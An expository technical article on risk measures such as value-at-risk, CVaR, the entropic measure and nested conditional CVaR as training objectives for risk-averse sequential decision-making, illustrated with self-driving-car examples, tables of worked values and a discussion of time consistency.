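# Nested conditional risk measures as training objectives for rare severe failures

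## Rare severe losses and how risk measures score them

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number, so that it can be compared with a certain loss or another uncertain one. The average is the simplest such rule. Others depend mainly on the worst outcomes, and banks, engineers and machine-learning researchers use them where a rare disaster matters more than ordinary outcomes. Nested conditional risk measures extend the idea to processes that unfold in steps by applying the rule again at every step to the risk that still lies ahead. They come from stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with decisions under uncertainty, and now also serve as training objectives, the quantities that learning algorithms try to minimise. How well they guard against rare, severe failures depends partly on the one-step measures inside them, which can be explained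 using a single uncertain loss.

### A system that acts in steps

A self-driving car travelling between two cities is, at each moment, in some situation (its position and speed, the traffic, the weather). It brakes, accelerates or changes lane, and it incurs a loss in time, fuel, wear or, occasionally, damage. The next situation depends partly on the action and partly on chance.

The standard mathematical description of such a system is the Markov decision process. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a cost $C(x,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $x$, a probability distribution $P(\cdot\mid x,a)$ over the next state, a starting state $x_0$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later costs count for less. "Markov" means the probability of the next state depends only on the present state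 and action, not on how the system got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing the system's action from either the current state or the whole history so far. One complete run is an episode, and its loss is the total $Z=\sum_t \gamma^t C(x_t,a_t)$. For a short trip, one can set $\gamma=1$, which makes $Z$ a plain sum. $Z$ is random, since the same policy on the same road will lose different amounts on different days. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a probability distribution of $Z$, which requires a way to rank these distributions. Rigter (2022) observes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that most algorithms rank them by their means and ignore the variation between episodes.

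Suppose there are two policies for the trip, and loss is measured relative to the fastest trip without incident. Policy A overtakes on narrow roads. It crashes with probability 0.001, at a loss of 1000, and otherwise loses nothing. Policy B stays behind the slow lorries and loses 2 every time. The expected loss is 0.001 × 1000 = 1 for A and 2 for B, so an algorithm that minimises the mean will choose A. The expected loss does not distinguish A from a policy that loses exactly 1 on every trip and never crashes.

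There is a good case for using the mean when losses are pooled. A firm that runs ten million trips a year and pays for all the damage will lose about 10 million under A and 20 million under B. Rigter grants that expected value is a natural objective when a policy runs many times and the fluctuations average out. The case is much weaker when losses are not pooled. A passenger is exposed to the outcome of her own trip, and Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that she would be happy to learn only that the car does not crash on average.

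One could keep the mean and assign a larger loss to the crash. Policy B scores better once that loss exceeds 2000. But the stated loss is then no longer the real one, and the designer has to find a suitable value for every kind of accident. Majumdar and Pavone call this "cost function hacking" and warn that careless versions of it produce irrational behaviour. One could instead score each policy by its worst possible outcome. Policy A then scores 1000 whether it crashes once in a thousand trips or once in a trillion, and the best way to avoid every crash is not to drive. Most of the measures that follow lie between the mean and the worst case.

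### Quantiles, tail averages and exponentials

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is a quantile. At level α it is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z>z)\le \alpha\}.$$

With α = 0.01, value-at-risk is the 99% quantile of the loss. Policy A loses more than 0 on only one trip in a thousand, so its value-at-risk at that level is 0, against 2 for B. The quantile is a worse guide to rare severe losses than the mean, because it would stay at 0 even if the loss from a crash were a million. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example. One controller has a loss of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another has a loss of 1, 1.99 or $10^{10}$ with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3 the value-at-risk is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the second scores slightly better despite its 20% chance of losing $10^{10}$.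 Limiting value-at-risk amounts to limiting the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold. Majumdar and Pavone accept that such a limit suits yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle, but it does not suit losses that vary in size.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes; average value-at-risk and expected shortfall are other names for it. Picture 100,000 trips under policy A, sorted by loss. The worst 1% are 1000 trips, about 100 of which are crashes and 900 of which lost nothing. Their average loss is 100. Policy B scores 2, as it does on every measure in this section, because its loss is certain. CVaR at α = 0.01 thus reverses the ranking by the mean. In symbols the tail average is

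$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\tau(Z)\,d\tau .$$

For policy A, the integrand is 1000 when τ is below 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so the integral is 1. Dividing by 0.01 gives 100 again.

CVaR is often described as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the value-at-risk. Chow and colleagues add the condition that the distribution must have no lump of probability exactly at the value-at-risk. Policy A has a very large lump there. Its value-at-risk is 0 and every trip loses at least 0, so this description would give the plain mean, 1. Counting only losses strictly above 0 would give 1000. Neither figure is the average of the worst 1%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare several definitions that agree for continuous losses but differ when the distribution has jumps, and they show that the measure can lose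 some of its good properties if the definition is chosen carelessly. Rare failures with a fixed loss create such jumps, so the integral is the safer definition.

How much the choice of α matters is easy to see on policy A:

| Level α | VaR of A | CVaR of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1000 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 1000 | 1000 | 2 |

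As α falls, CVaR rises steadily, while value-at-risk jumps from zero to the full loss once α is below the crash probability. For a policy that loses $L$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, CVaR equals $L\,p/\alpha$ when $p$ is below α, and $L$ otherwise. Policy B has the lower CVaR at every α below 0.5, so even mild caution is enough to reject policy A. But CVaR is still an ordinary average within the tail. At α = 0.01, a loss of 10,000 with probability 0.0001 scores 100, the same as policy A. CVaR therefore gives rare losses more weight than the mean does, but when two losses in the tail have the same expected size, it gives no extra weight to the rarer and larger one.

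Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a second form of the measure, which is the one that most algorithms use:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{w}\Big\{\,w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-w)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(Z-w)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $w$, or zero if it does not. One can read $w$ as a reserve. Money in the reserve costs its face value, and any shortfall costs $1/\alpha$ times its face value on average. For policy A at α = 0.01, a reserve between 0 and 1000 gives $w + 100 \times 0.001 \times (1000-w) = 100 + 0.9w$. The best reserve is therefore 0, and the minimum is 100. A negative reserve does worse, since every trip would then fall short of it. The minimising $w$ is also the value-at-risk (the smallest one, if there are several), so a single calculation yields both numbers.

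One can minimise the expression over the decision and $w$ together, without finding the quantile first. It is convex in $w$, and an average over samples can replace the expectation. For portfolios, the sampled problem reduces to a linear program. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that the loss distribution has no jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete losses, such as those of policy A.

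Their paper also shows that the same portfolio minimises the variance, the value-at-risk and the CVaR if portfolio losses follow a normal distribution, α is at most 0.5, and the requirement on expected return is binding. The choice among these measures makes a difference when the tail of the loss distribution is not normal, and the tail is very far from normal for a policy that is harmless 999 times in 1000.

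The entropic risk measure takes another route and passes the loss through an exponential:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(Z)=\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta Z}\big],\qquad \theta>0.$$

The parameter θ sets the degree of risk aversion. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) notes, in terms of rewards, that the entropic measure approaches the mean as the parameter goes to zero and the worst case as it goes to infinity. Policy A scores about 1.7 at θ = 0.001, 3.2 at θ = 0.002 and 314 at θ = 0.01, so it starts to score worse than B at a θ of roughly 0.0013. Unlike CVaR, the entropic measure has no cut-off between the tail and the rest of the distribution. It is also very sensitive to the size of a loss and, once θ is large, fairly insensitive to its probability. At θ = 0.05, policy A scores about 862, and it would still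 score about 724 if the crash were a thousand times rarer.

### The axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties, or axioms, that any sensible measure of financial risk should satisfy, and called measures that satisfy them "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone explain the axioms through a fictional agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must pay a deposit ρ(Z) to cover any costs the robot may incur, and the axioms are conditions that a reasonable deposit should meet.

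- Monotonicity: if $Z\le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$. A car that costs less in rain and in sunshine cannot need the larger deposit.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z+c)=\rho(Z)+c$. A fixed fee of $c$ on top of the uncertain costs calls for exactly $c$ more.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z)=\lambda\rho(Z)$ for $\lambda\ge 0$. Changing the currency should change nothing but the units.
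- Convexity: for any share $t$ between 0 and 1, the blend $M=tZ+(1-t)Z'$ satisfies $\rho(M)\le t\,\rho(Z)+(1-t)\,\rho(Z')$. Spreading a stake over two ventures should not be riskier than the two risks averaged.

Many texts replace convexity with subadditivity, $\rho(Z+Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$, which requires that the deposit for two robots together be no more than the sum of their separate deposits. Given positive homogeneity, the two conditions are equivalent.

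CVaR satisfies all four, as do the mean and the worst case. Value-at-risk fails the last. Under policy A, one car has a value-at-risk of 0 at α = 0.01. For eleven such cars that crash independently, the chance of at least one crash is about 0.0109, just above 1%, so the fleet's value-at-risk is 1000, even though the individual values sum to 0. The fleet's CVaR is about 1005, below the 1100 obtained by adding the cars' individual CVaRs of 100. Such considerations have also affected guidelines for banks. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value-at-risk with CVaR for market risk.

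Adding the variance to the mean, which is common in robotics, violates monotonicity. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one controller has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, and another has losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same situations. The first controller's loss is never higher and sometimes lower, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 against 3.44 for the second, because the loss of 1 increases the variance.

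The entropic measure fails positive homogeneity. At θ = 0.001, policy A scores 1.7. With the same losses expressed in tenths of a unit and the same θ, it scores about 3137 tenths, or 314 units. Users therefore have to choose θ for a particular scale of loss and adjust it when the scale changes. The measure is still convex, but it is not subadditive, because doubling a gamble can more than double its score.

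It is debatable how binding the axioms are, though monotonicity is much harder to give up than subadditivity. Majumdar and Pavone themselves wonder whether subadditivity makes sense for low-level control, where a humanoid robot's posture and gaze direction are two terms in one cost and no one could run them separately to diversify.

Law invariance matters a great deal when there are several steps, although it is not part of the definition of coherence. A measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the loss. If a fair coin decides whether a trip costs 1 or 10, the deposit is the same whichever side stands for which cost. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists the mean, value-at-risk, CVaR and the entropic measure among the law-invariant measures. Shapiro and Li (2026) note in *Statistical robustness and time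 consistency in risk averse optimization* that a few false records in the data can greatly change the value of a law-invariant coherent measure.

### CVaR as a contest with an adversary

CVaR has a third form, the dual, and it explains much of what happens when the measure meets a sequence of steps. Imagine an adversary who wants the expected loss to be as high as possible and who may change the probabilities. The adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by a factor ξ of at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must still sum to 1. The CVaR is the highest expected loss that the adversary can reach:

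$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1 .$$

At α = 0.01 the largest permitted factor is 100. Against policy A, the adversary applies this factor to the crash, raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.1 and lowering the probability of a safe trip from 0.999 to 0.9. The expected loss becomes 0.1 × 1000 = 100, the same number as before. At α = 0.001 the factor is 1000, so the crash becomes certain and the score reaches 1000. Reducing α further does not raise the score. The adversary cannot change the score of policy B, because that policy has only one outcome.

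Majumdar and Pavone state the general theorem that all coherent measures have a form like this one, in which the adversary picks the worst distribution from a fixed set. The measures differ only in which distributions the set contains.

The dual form also gives a reason for caution that does not depend on risk aversion. The crash probability of 0.001 is an estimate, probably from a simulator or limited records. Policy A has the lower expected loss only if the true probability is below 0.002, so an error by a factor of two could change the choice. Minimising CVaR at α = 0.01 protects against errors by a factor of up to 100. Chow and colleagues build on this reading and treat sensitivity to risk and robustness to modelling errors as one problem. However, a failure to which the model assigns zero probability adds nothing to the CVaR at any level, because multiplying zero by any factor still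 gives zero.

### Once for the episode or again at each step

So far the whole trip has counted as one draw from a distribution. But the car makes thousands of decisions, and learns a little more about how the trip is going before each one. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) distinguishes between applying a risk measure once to the total loss and applying it at every step. The two can give different answers even when there is no decision to make. In an example of Rigter's, a system takes two steps, and at each step a fair coin decides between a good and a bad transition. The four possible runs are equally likely, and the two largest losses are 4 and 2. CVaR at α = 0.5, applied once to the episode loss, is the average of these two losses, 3. Applied at each step, it treats the bad transition as certain both times, and the result is 4.

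Chow and colleagues describe applying CVaR once, to the loss of the whole episode, as giving the adversary a single budget for distorting probabilities, which it must spread over the run. If CVaR is instead applied again at each step, to the risk that remains, the budget is renewed each time, and the worst can happen at every step. A designer who has chosen CVaR and a value of α therefore still has to choose between these two methods.

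## Conditional risk measures and how they are composed

Applying CVaR again at every step requires a version that works in the middle of an episode, when only part of the loss is known. For example, a car takes two hours to cross a mountain pass. In the first hour, ice forms on the road with probability 0.1. If the road is icy, the car skids in the second hour with probability 0.1 and loses 100. If the road is dry, it loses nothing. At the start, the probability of losing 100 is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An hour later, the probability is either 0.1 or 0, and the CVaR of the remaining loss at α = 0.1 is 100 on the icy road and 0 on the dry one.

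### Conditional and dynamic risk measures

Those two numbers are the output of a conditional risk measure, which measures the remaining risk given the observations so far. Unlike an ordinary risk measure, it gives a separate number for each possible history up to a given time, so its output is random until then. Before the car sets out, the conditional CVaR one hour into the trip is a random variable that equals 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

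*Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (Shapiro and Pichler, 2016) suggests picturing such a process as a tree. The root is the start, each node is a history up to some time, and the branches that leave a node are the ways that history can continue. A one-step conditional risk measure $\rho_t$ takes a value for every node at time $t+1$ and returns a value for every node at time $t$, computing each one from only the branches that leave its node. Conditional CVaR replaces the expectation in Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve formula with the conditional expectation given $h_t$, the history up to time $t$, so the best reserve may differ from node to node.

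*Conditional Risk Mappings* (Ruszczyński and Shapiro, 2006) extends the axioms for ordinary risk measures to conditional ones, defining conditional convex risk mappings by monotonicity, convexity and translation invariance. Monotonicity and convexity must hold at every node. Translation invariance becomes stronger, because the amount $Y$ in $\rho_t(Z+Y)=\rho_t(Z)+Y$ can be anything known at time $t$. For example, a toll paid in the first hour may have been uncertain at the start, but once that hour has passed it is a known sum and adds exactly that amount to the risk. A conditional measure that also satisfies positive homogeneity is coherent.

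A dynamic risk measure is a sequence of conditional risk measures, one for each time, that each evaluate all costs from that time on. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, require only that each measure in the sequence be monotone, so evaluations at different times need not be related. Papers on reinforcement learning often use "dynamic" and "nested" as synonyms, but a dynamic risk measure does not have to be nested, as Rojas and Lee (2025) point out in *Ergodic Risk Measures*.

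### The backward recursion

A nested risk measure ties the evaluations together by building all of them from one-step measures. Let $C_t$ be the cost at time $t$, which becomes known at that time, and set the discount factor to 1. The nested value at the start is

$$C_0+\rho_0\Big(C_1+\rho_1\big(C_2+\dots+\rho_{T-1}(C_T)\cdots\big)\Big).$$

A nested risk measure is computed backwards in time. The innermost measure, $\rho_{T-1}$, turns the final cost into a value at each node one step before the end. Adding the cost at that node gives the quantity that $\rho_{T-2}$ evaluates, and so on back to the root. If every one-step measure is CVaR, the result is nested CVaR, also called iterated CVaR. The level α can differ between steps, as in the definition Pichler and Schlotter (2018) give in *Martingale Characterizations Of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems*.

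If every $\rho_t$ is a conditional mean, the recursion returns the mean of the episode loss, because the mean of the conditional means is the overall mean. CVaR lacks this property, so nested CVaR generally differs from the CVaR of the episode loss. Nested CVaR is still coherent because, as Shapiro and Pichler observe, a composition of coherent one-step measures is coherent.

The recursion can also be read as a chain of insurance contracts. At each time, the operator buys cover for the coming period only. The price of the next contract depends on what happens during that period, so the current contract has to cover that uncertain price as well as the period's own cost. The nested value is the total price of the protection bought this way.

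All of this takes the policy as given. To choose one, the designer also minimises at every node:

$$V_t(h_t)=\min_{a}\Big\{C_t(h_t,a)+\rho_t\big(V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\big)\Big\}.$$

Solving a problem backwards like this is called dynamic programming, and Ruszczyński and Shapiro derived dynamic programming relations for multistage problems with conditional risk mappings. Monotonicity justifies taking the minimum separately at each node, because lowering the value at a later node cannot raise the value at the root. Suppose that on the icy road the driver can wait for a gritting lorry, with a guaranteed loss of 20. Driving on has a CVaR of 100, so waiting gives the minimum, and the value at the icy node is 20. The driver reaches that node with probability 0.1, so the value at the start, using CVaR at α = 0.1, is also 20.

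### What the Markov condition adds

Everything in these equations may depend on the whole history. A process with ten possible situations at each of twenty steps has $10^{20}$ complete histories, far too many for a table of values. Ruszczyński's 2010 paper *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* introduced Markov risk measures, which make the table manageable.

A Markov process is not enough by itself, because the designer could still, for instance, use a smaller α after a costly first hour. The same state would then have different values after different histories. Under a Markov risk measure, the one-step measure, like the transition probabilities, depends on the past only through the present state. The recursion becomes

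$$V_t(x)=\min_{a}\Big\{C(x,a)+\gamma\,\rho\big(V_{t+1}(x')\mid x,a\big)\Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the random next state. With ten states and twenty steps, that is 200 values. Replacing ρ with the mean gives the standard equation for an ordinary Markov decision process, so the risk-averse problem needs no more states than the risk-neutral one. Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, contrast this with methods that optimise a risk measure of the cumulative payoff, which have to enlarge the state.

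Ruszczyński studied two models, one with a fixed final step and one that runs forever with discounted costs. In the second, $V$ no longer depends on time, and value iteration finds it by applying the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly until the values settle. He also developed a risk-averse version of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and proved that it converges.

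This framework is appealing partly because Ruszczyński showed that, under mild conditions, time-consistent evaluation leads to a recursion of this kind. But the recursion also changes what the objective measures, as an example with two mountain passes shows.

### The same loss in one draw and in two

A neighbouring pass never has ice, but in the second hour a rockfall hits the car without warning with probability 0.01 and causes a loss of 100. Otherwise the loss is 0. The episode loss has the same distribution as on the icy pass, so on both passes the mean is 1 and the end-of-episode CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 10.

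To calculate the nested value of the rockfall, we first take the conditional CVaR at each node after the first hour. The rockfall is independent of what happened in that hour, so the conditional CVaR is 10 at every node. The one-step measure at the start is then applied to a constant 10, so the nested value is also 10. As Shapiro and Pichler note, nesting makes no difference when the earlier observations are independent of the loss.

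On the icy pass, with no option to wait, the conditional CVaR after one hour is 100 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 100 if there is ice and 0 if there is none. Seen from the start, this conditional CVaR has a 0.1 probability of being 100, so its own CVaR at α = 0.1, the average of its worst tenth, is 100. The nested value is therefore ten times as large as for the rockfall, and the same as if a skid were certain.

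Two losses with the same distribution thus have different nested values, so nested CVaR is not law-invariant, even though the CVaR at each step is. Pichler and Schlotter make the same point about nested measures in general. What matters, besides the distribution, is how the uncertainty is resolved over time. To see how much, let ice form with probability $q$ and let the chance of a skid on ice be $0.01/q$, so that the overall probability stays at 0.01:

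| Probability of ice | Probability of a skid on ice | End-of-episode CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |

The nested value peaks when the two events are equally unlikely. It returns to 10 when either hour settles everything by itself.

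The history contains only what the system observes. If the car cannot detect ice, the first hour provides no information about it, and the nested value of the icy pass falls from 100 to 10, even though the road is the same, the car skids just as often, and no one acts on the warning in either case. Merging the two hours into a single time step has the same effect. A designer who changes the sensors or the length of a time step therefore also changes the objective, unless they adjust α to compensate.

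Nesting usually raises the value, but it can lower it. Suppose the road over a third pass is closed with probability 0.1, in which case the car takes a detour and always loses 60. If the road is open, the car crashes with probability 0.05 and loses 100. After the first step, the conditional CVaR is 60 if the road is closed and 100 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 50 if it is open. The worst tenth of these values consists entirely of closed roads, so the nested CVaR is 60. The worst tenth of complete episodes includes all the crashes, which have an overall probability of 0.045, and the rest are detours. Its average loss is (0.045 × 100 + 0.055 × 60) / 0.1 = 78. Shapiro and Pichler mention that such reversals exist. Pichler and Schlotter quote an upper bound: nested CVaR can be no larger than the end-of-episode CVaR at the product of the step levels. For two steps at 0.1, that level is 0.01, and the nested CVaR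 for the icy pass equals the bound.

### Three constructions that resemble nesting

It is easy to mistake other ways of combining CVaR with time for nesting, and they can behave very differently.

The simplest composition adds the risks of the individual costs, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_1)+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_2)+\dots$, each evaluated separately from the start. This sum does not depend on whether bad steps coincide. Suppose that in each of two hours the car loses 50 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1 each hour contributes 50, so the sum is 100. That is right if the two losses always occur together, since the episode then loses 100 with probability 0.1. If they never occur together, no episode loses more than 50, yet the sum is still 100. Nested CVaR gives 100 in the first case and 50 in the second, because the measure at the start is applied to the first hour's cost plus the risk that follows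 it.

Expected conditional risk measures are closer relatives. Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, use them for processes without a final step. In terms of costs, and for a finite number of steps without discounting, the definition is

$$C_0+\rho_0(C_1)+\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_{t-1}(C_t)\big].$$

At each time step, this construction computes the conditional risk of the next cost alone, then averages that risk over all possible histories up to that time. On the icy pass, the conditional CVaR of the second hour's cost is 100 with ice and 0 without. Ice has probability 0.1, so the average is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Nested CVaR would take a second tail average instead of this mean.

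The sum can be rewritten in a nested form, and Yu and Shen prove that it is time-consistent, so it is understandably confused with the ordinary recursion. Shapiro and Pichler distinguish the two because each operator in the rewritten sum spans two time steps. The later risk is averaged over everything that can happen in the first step before $\rho_0$ is applied, so it enters $\rho_0$ as a constant.

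The gap is widest for failures preceded by a warning. Suppose an engine fault occurs in the first hour with probability 0.01 and always leads to a bill of 100 in the second. Once the fault has occurred, the bill is certain, so its conditional CVaR is just 100. Averaging over histories then gives 1, which is the plain mean and puts no extra weight on the rare failure, whereas nested CVaR gives 10. However, the expected version is easier to compute. Yu and Shen turn the problem into an ordinary risk-neutral one with an additional decision variable.

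| Loss, at α = 0.1 | End-of-episode CVaR | Nested CVaR | Sum of per-step CVaRs | Expected conditional CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockfall without warning | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ice, then a possible skid | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Engine fault, then a certain bill | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Two losses of 50, always together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| Two losses of 50, never together | 50 | 50 | 100 | 95 |

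The last two rows show an awkward property of the expected version: it assigns much higher risk to two losses that never coincide than to two that always do. This happens because, when the losses always coincide, the second is predictable and enters only at its mean.

Finally, one can re-apply the same CVaR at each state to the full distribution of the remaining loss. In the icy pass example, this gives 10 at the start and, an hour later, 100 if there is ice or 0 if there is none. Nested CVaR gives the same two values one step before the end. The two measures differ at the start because re-applied CVaR is computed from the distribution of the episode loss, whereas nested CVaR is computed from the later values of 100 and 0. Re-applied CVaR is therefore a dynamic risk measure but not a nested one. Haskell and colleagues warn that it can lead to inconsistent judgements of the same prospects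 at different times.

### What a nested value means

An end-of-episode CVaR of 10 at α = 0.1 means that the average loss in the worst tenth of trips is 10, which anyone can check with a long enough list of trip losses. The nested value of 100 for the icy pass is not such an average, and a list of trip losses can't be used to confirm it, because the icy pass and the rockfall pass would produce the same list.

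With α = 0.1 at both steps, the nested value of 100 on the icy pass is the average over the worst 1% of trips, while the nested value of 60 on the pass with the detour is the average over the worst 17.5%. The fraction of worst trips whose average matches the nested value therefore depends on the process, and in general on the policy as well, so a designer cannot choose α by deciding what share of episodes to worry about.

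Haskell and colleagues report earlier authors' arguments that nested measures are hard to elicit, interpret and justify, and that they don't match what decision-makers mean by risk over time. One practical difficulty is that someone has to choose a suitable one-step measure for every period and state. Haskell and colleagues also cite work in which nested measures lead to overly conservative assessments. In reinforcement learning, Rojas and Lee describe nested measures as typically hard to interpret and see interpretability as the main advantage of end-of-episode measures.

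One reply is that the value should be read as a certainty equivalent, not as an average over episodes. Coache and Jaimungal interpret the risk at time $t$ as a charge that one would be willing to incur at that time in place of all future costs. Nesting makes this recursive, so the charge acceptable now replaces the present cost plus the charge that would be acceptable at the next step. This gives every number in the recursion a meaning, but it does not make the numbers reasonable. On the icy road, the driver would pay 100 to escape a 10% chance of losing 100. At the start, she would pay 100 to escape a 1% chance of the same loss. Few people would accept the second bargain if it were put to them that way, and a single insurance policy for the whole trip, priced by CVaR at the same level, would cost her 10. The interpretation justifies nesting well for an operator who can buy cover only one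 period at a time, such as a firm that must set aside capital afresh each quarter, but less well for a car.

The other reply starts from the dual form, in which nested CVaR becomes a series of contests with the adversary, one per step. For two steps it is

$$C_0+\max_{\xi_0}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\xi_0\Big(C_1+\max_{\xi_1}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\xi_1C_2\mid h_1\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where each factor lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and has a conditional mean of 1. Coache and Jaimungal write their training objective in this form for any number of steps. For convex measures that are not coherent, they subtract a penalty that depends on how the adversary changes the probabilities.

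On the icy pass at α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of ice from 0.1 to 1 and then do the same for the skid, so the loss of 100 becomes certain. The rockfall depends on a single draw, so the adversary can raise its probability only from 0.01 to 0.1, for an expected loss of 10. The nested value is therefore an average over episodes of a worse process than the one in the model.

This defence is better because it rests on possible errors in the model rather than on taste. Suppose the designer estimated the frequency of ice from weather records and the frequency of skids from track tests. Both estimates could be too low, and the error in one does not limit the error in the other. It is then reasonable to allow for error at each step separately, even though treating the steps independently looked arbitrary as a description of risk aversion. But if the designer trusts the individual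 probabilities and simply dislikes bad trips, or if good records put the overall frequency of skids close to 1 in 100, the evidence already rules out the adversary's worst case, and 100 is a poor summary of the danger.

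## What time consistency requires and what it rules out

The usual argument for nested objectives is that they are time-consistent. A plan that minimises a tail measure over complete episodes may, halfway through an episode, no longer minimise the same measure over what remains. A nested objective avoids this conflict. The value of avoiding it depends mainly on whether anything re-optimises the plan partway through the episode.

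### A plan abandoned halfway

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows the conflict in a problem with two decisions. The paper uses rewards, which are restated here as losses, so a negative loss is a gain. At the start, an agent (the system that makes the choices) can go left, for a guaranteed loss of 4, or right. Going right brings a gain of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a point B, where the agent chooses again. Going right at B ends the episode with a loss of 0, while going left brings a loss of 2 with probability 0.1 and a gain of 1 with probability 0.9.

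At α = 0.1, the two plans that begin by going right compare as follows:

| Plan | Episode loss (probability) | CVaR at the start | CVaR of the remaining loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then left | 2 (0.01), −1 (0.09), −2 (0.9) | −0.7 | 2 |
| Right, then right | 0 (0.1), −2 (0.9) | 0 | 0 |

The episodes that pass through B make up exactly the worst tenth, so the CVaR of "right, then left" measured from the start is the average loss at B, 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7. At B, the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes consists only of the loss of 2. An agent that applies CVaR again at the same level will therefore abandon its plan and go right. It then has the losses of "right, then right", which is 0.7 worse by the CVaR measured from the start.

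In this tree the conflict arises for every α between 0.03 and 0.3. Above that range, going left at B is best from both points of view, and below it, going right is best from both. Gagne and Dayan point out that CVaR becomes the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α goes to 0, and that the mean and the worst case are both time-consistent.

Nested CVaR at α = 0.1 first evaluates the actions at B, where going right has the lower value, 0, and carries that value back to the start. It therefore selects "right, then right" from the outset. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same tree and find that nested CVaR selects these actions at every α up to 0.3.

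### Consistent evaluations and consistent policies

Consistency of evaluations is a condition on a family of conditional risk measures and doesn't involve a choice of action. If two prospects have the same losses up to some later time, and the first then has no higher remaining risk than the second whatever has happened, the first must also have no higher risk at the start. CVaR re-applied to the remaining loss violates this condition in the tree. After the first step, "right, then right" has a risk of 0 at B, while its rival has a risk of 2, and both have a risk of −2 on the other branch. Yet "right, then right" has the higher CVaR at the start.

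The consistency of policies concerns optimal choices and goes back to Richard Bellman's 1957 principle that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the resulting state. Shapiro and Pichler call this vague because it doesn't specify what "optimal" means at later times. In their definition, a policy that is optimal at the start is time-consistent if, at every later time, the rest of it minimises the conditional risk measure chosen for that time. Whether a policy is time-consistent therefore depends on the family of conditional measures chosen.

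A policy can be consistent even when the evaluations are not. At α = 0.5, an agent that re-applies CVaR goes left at B as planned, although the same measure causes conflicts in other problems. Consistent evaluations guarantee a consistent policy when the optimal policy is unique, but if several policies are optimal, some may be inconsistent.

### Scenarios that can no longer happen

Neither definition restricts the choice of conditional measures. Shapiro proposed in 2009, and Shapiro and Pichler repeat, that what is optimal at a later time should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. The mean meets this requirement, and so does any nested measure whose one-step measures are fixed in advance, because the value at a node depends only on the branches that leave it.

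End-of-episode CVaR does not meet this requirement. Suppose we change only the branch that bypasses B, so that it brings a loss of 3 with probability 0.08 and the gain of 2 with probability 0.82. The worst tenth of episodes now includes all the losses of 3, which leaves room for only a fifth of the episodes that pass through B. The CVaR is 2.5 for "right, then left" and 2.4 for "right, then right", so the best plan is now to go right at B. The best action at B therefore depends on the outcomes in a branch that an agent at B can no longer reach.

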